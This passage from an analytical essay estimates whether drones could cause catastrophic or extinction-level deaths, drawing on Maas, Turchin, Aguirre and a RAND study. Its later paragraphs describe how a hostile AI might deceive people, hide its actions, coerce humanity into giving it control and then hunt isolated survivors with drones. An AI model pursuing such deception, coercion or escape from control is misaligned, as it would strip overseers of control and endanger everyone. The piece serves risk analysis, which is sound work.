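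Russia uses roughly 2,600 drones a week to keep up the pressure on the Kherson region. Doing the same in 100 regions would take about 13.5 million drones a year, well above the 9.6 million consumer drones that Maas and colleagues expect the industry to sell in 2030. Drones that could wait for long periods without a pilot might reduce that number, perhaps by a lot. For now, keeping even 100 regions in Kherson's condition would strain the world's whole drone industry, and people in Kherson have held out.

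Maas and colleagues consider another route, in which attacks on a few facilities that much of the world relies on cause shortages far away. They think this could lead to a regional or even global disaster. They note that such attacks don't seem to require autonomous weapons, and that it is unclear whether the deaths would reach a million. Compact facilities suit point defense, so governments can reduce this danger without defending whole countries.

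Drones might do the most damage by starting other wars. Turchin and Denkenberger think that small killer drones are more likely to add to global instability than to cause a catastrophe alone. Attackers can use them anonymously and face fewer barriers to escalation than with nuclear weapons. Aguirre worries that autonomous weapons will react to one another too fast for people to step in. He cites published estimates of the chance of a nuclear war between major powers in the next few decades, which range from about 0.5 to 20 percent. He calculates that if autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its value, they would cause between 500,000 and 150 million expected deaths. The range is wide because he multiplies two very uncertain numbers, but even the low end is many times the death toll of the drone attacks in Ukraine and the Gulf.

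A hostile AI could worsen this existing danger with far fewer drones than an attack on whole populations would take. Better air defenses over villages would not help. Direct communication lines between rival governments and reliable ways to establish who launched an attack would help.

### Killing everyone

An attacker that wants to kill everyone can't pick only soft targets. It also has to reach people in defended cities and people in remote places who survive the first attacks. Target substitution, the attacker's greatest advantage in the earlier examples, therefore no longer helps.

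The distances that make rural people expensive to protect would also make them hard for an attacker to find. Short-range drones fly some tens of kilometers, so the attacker would have to bring them within that distance of every inhabited place on Earth and keep replacing them as batteries and parts failed. The attack would be limited by the number of drones, the factories that make them and the means of moving them.

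The December 2 attack on Kyiv killed about one person for every three drones, an exceptionally high rate. Even at that rate, reaching the million deaths in Maas and colleagues' definition would take about three million drones, more than 50 times as many as Russia launched in 2025. A million deaths would be one of the worst disasters in history, but more than 99.9 percent of humanity would still be alive.

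Turchin reached a similar conclusion in an earlier study, which Maas and colleagues summarize. He thinks drone swarms could become a catastrophic risk only if more advanced AI arrives late, drones cost less than $1 each, defenses fall behind, and militaries adopt swarms as a strategic weapon. Even then, he thinks swarms alone are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, though they could contribute to the collapse of civilization in a large global war.

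His result holds only if advanced AI arrives late, presumably because he expects advanced AI to be the greater danger by then, with or without drones. His conclusion therefore applies to drones in human hands, not to a hostile AI. His calculations about numbers and distance would still apply to an AI attacker, but the price of drones and the capacity to make them might change if an AI could run factories much better than people do. At today's prices of around $500, his cost condition is far from met.

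A 2025 RAND study led by Vermeer examined whether AI could cause human extinction, but did not consider drones. The team started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They judged that nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction, and that causing it through engineered diseases or climate change would be immensely difficult but not impossible.

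Dispersal matters so much because, by Vermeer's numbers, killing 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. *Extinction of the human species* likewise says that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment people live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Vermeer's team also found that an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that could cause it, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep operating without people after society began to collapse in order to reach the survivors.

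Drones could matter for that last step. RAND doubted that disease could kill everyone mainly because some communities would isolate themselves, and in *AI 2027* drones find people like them. By then, air defenses would make little difference because hardly anyone would be left to run them. The most useful protection would come earlier, from pandemic surveillance and from keeping AI systems away from the laboratories and factories they would need. Vermeer recommends the surveillance, along with cutting nuclear arsenals and investing in AI safety research.

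The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND looked at only three methods and could not know what a much more capable AI would think of. That is a fair criticism of any list of methods, but it also makes the claim of danger hard to test. Its stronger objection is that an AI doesn't have to kill everyone in one campaign. If it first gained control by coercion or deception, nobody could stop it, and it could take as long as it liked. The number of drones and the rate of production, which severely limit a sudden attack, would then hardly matter. Defenders should therefore worry most about an AI that aims to coerce people, even if what they fear is extinction.
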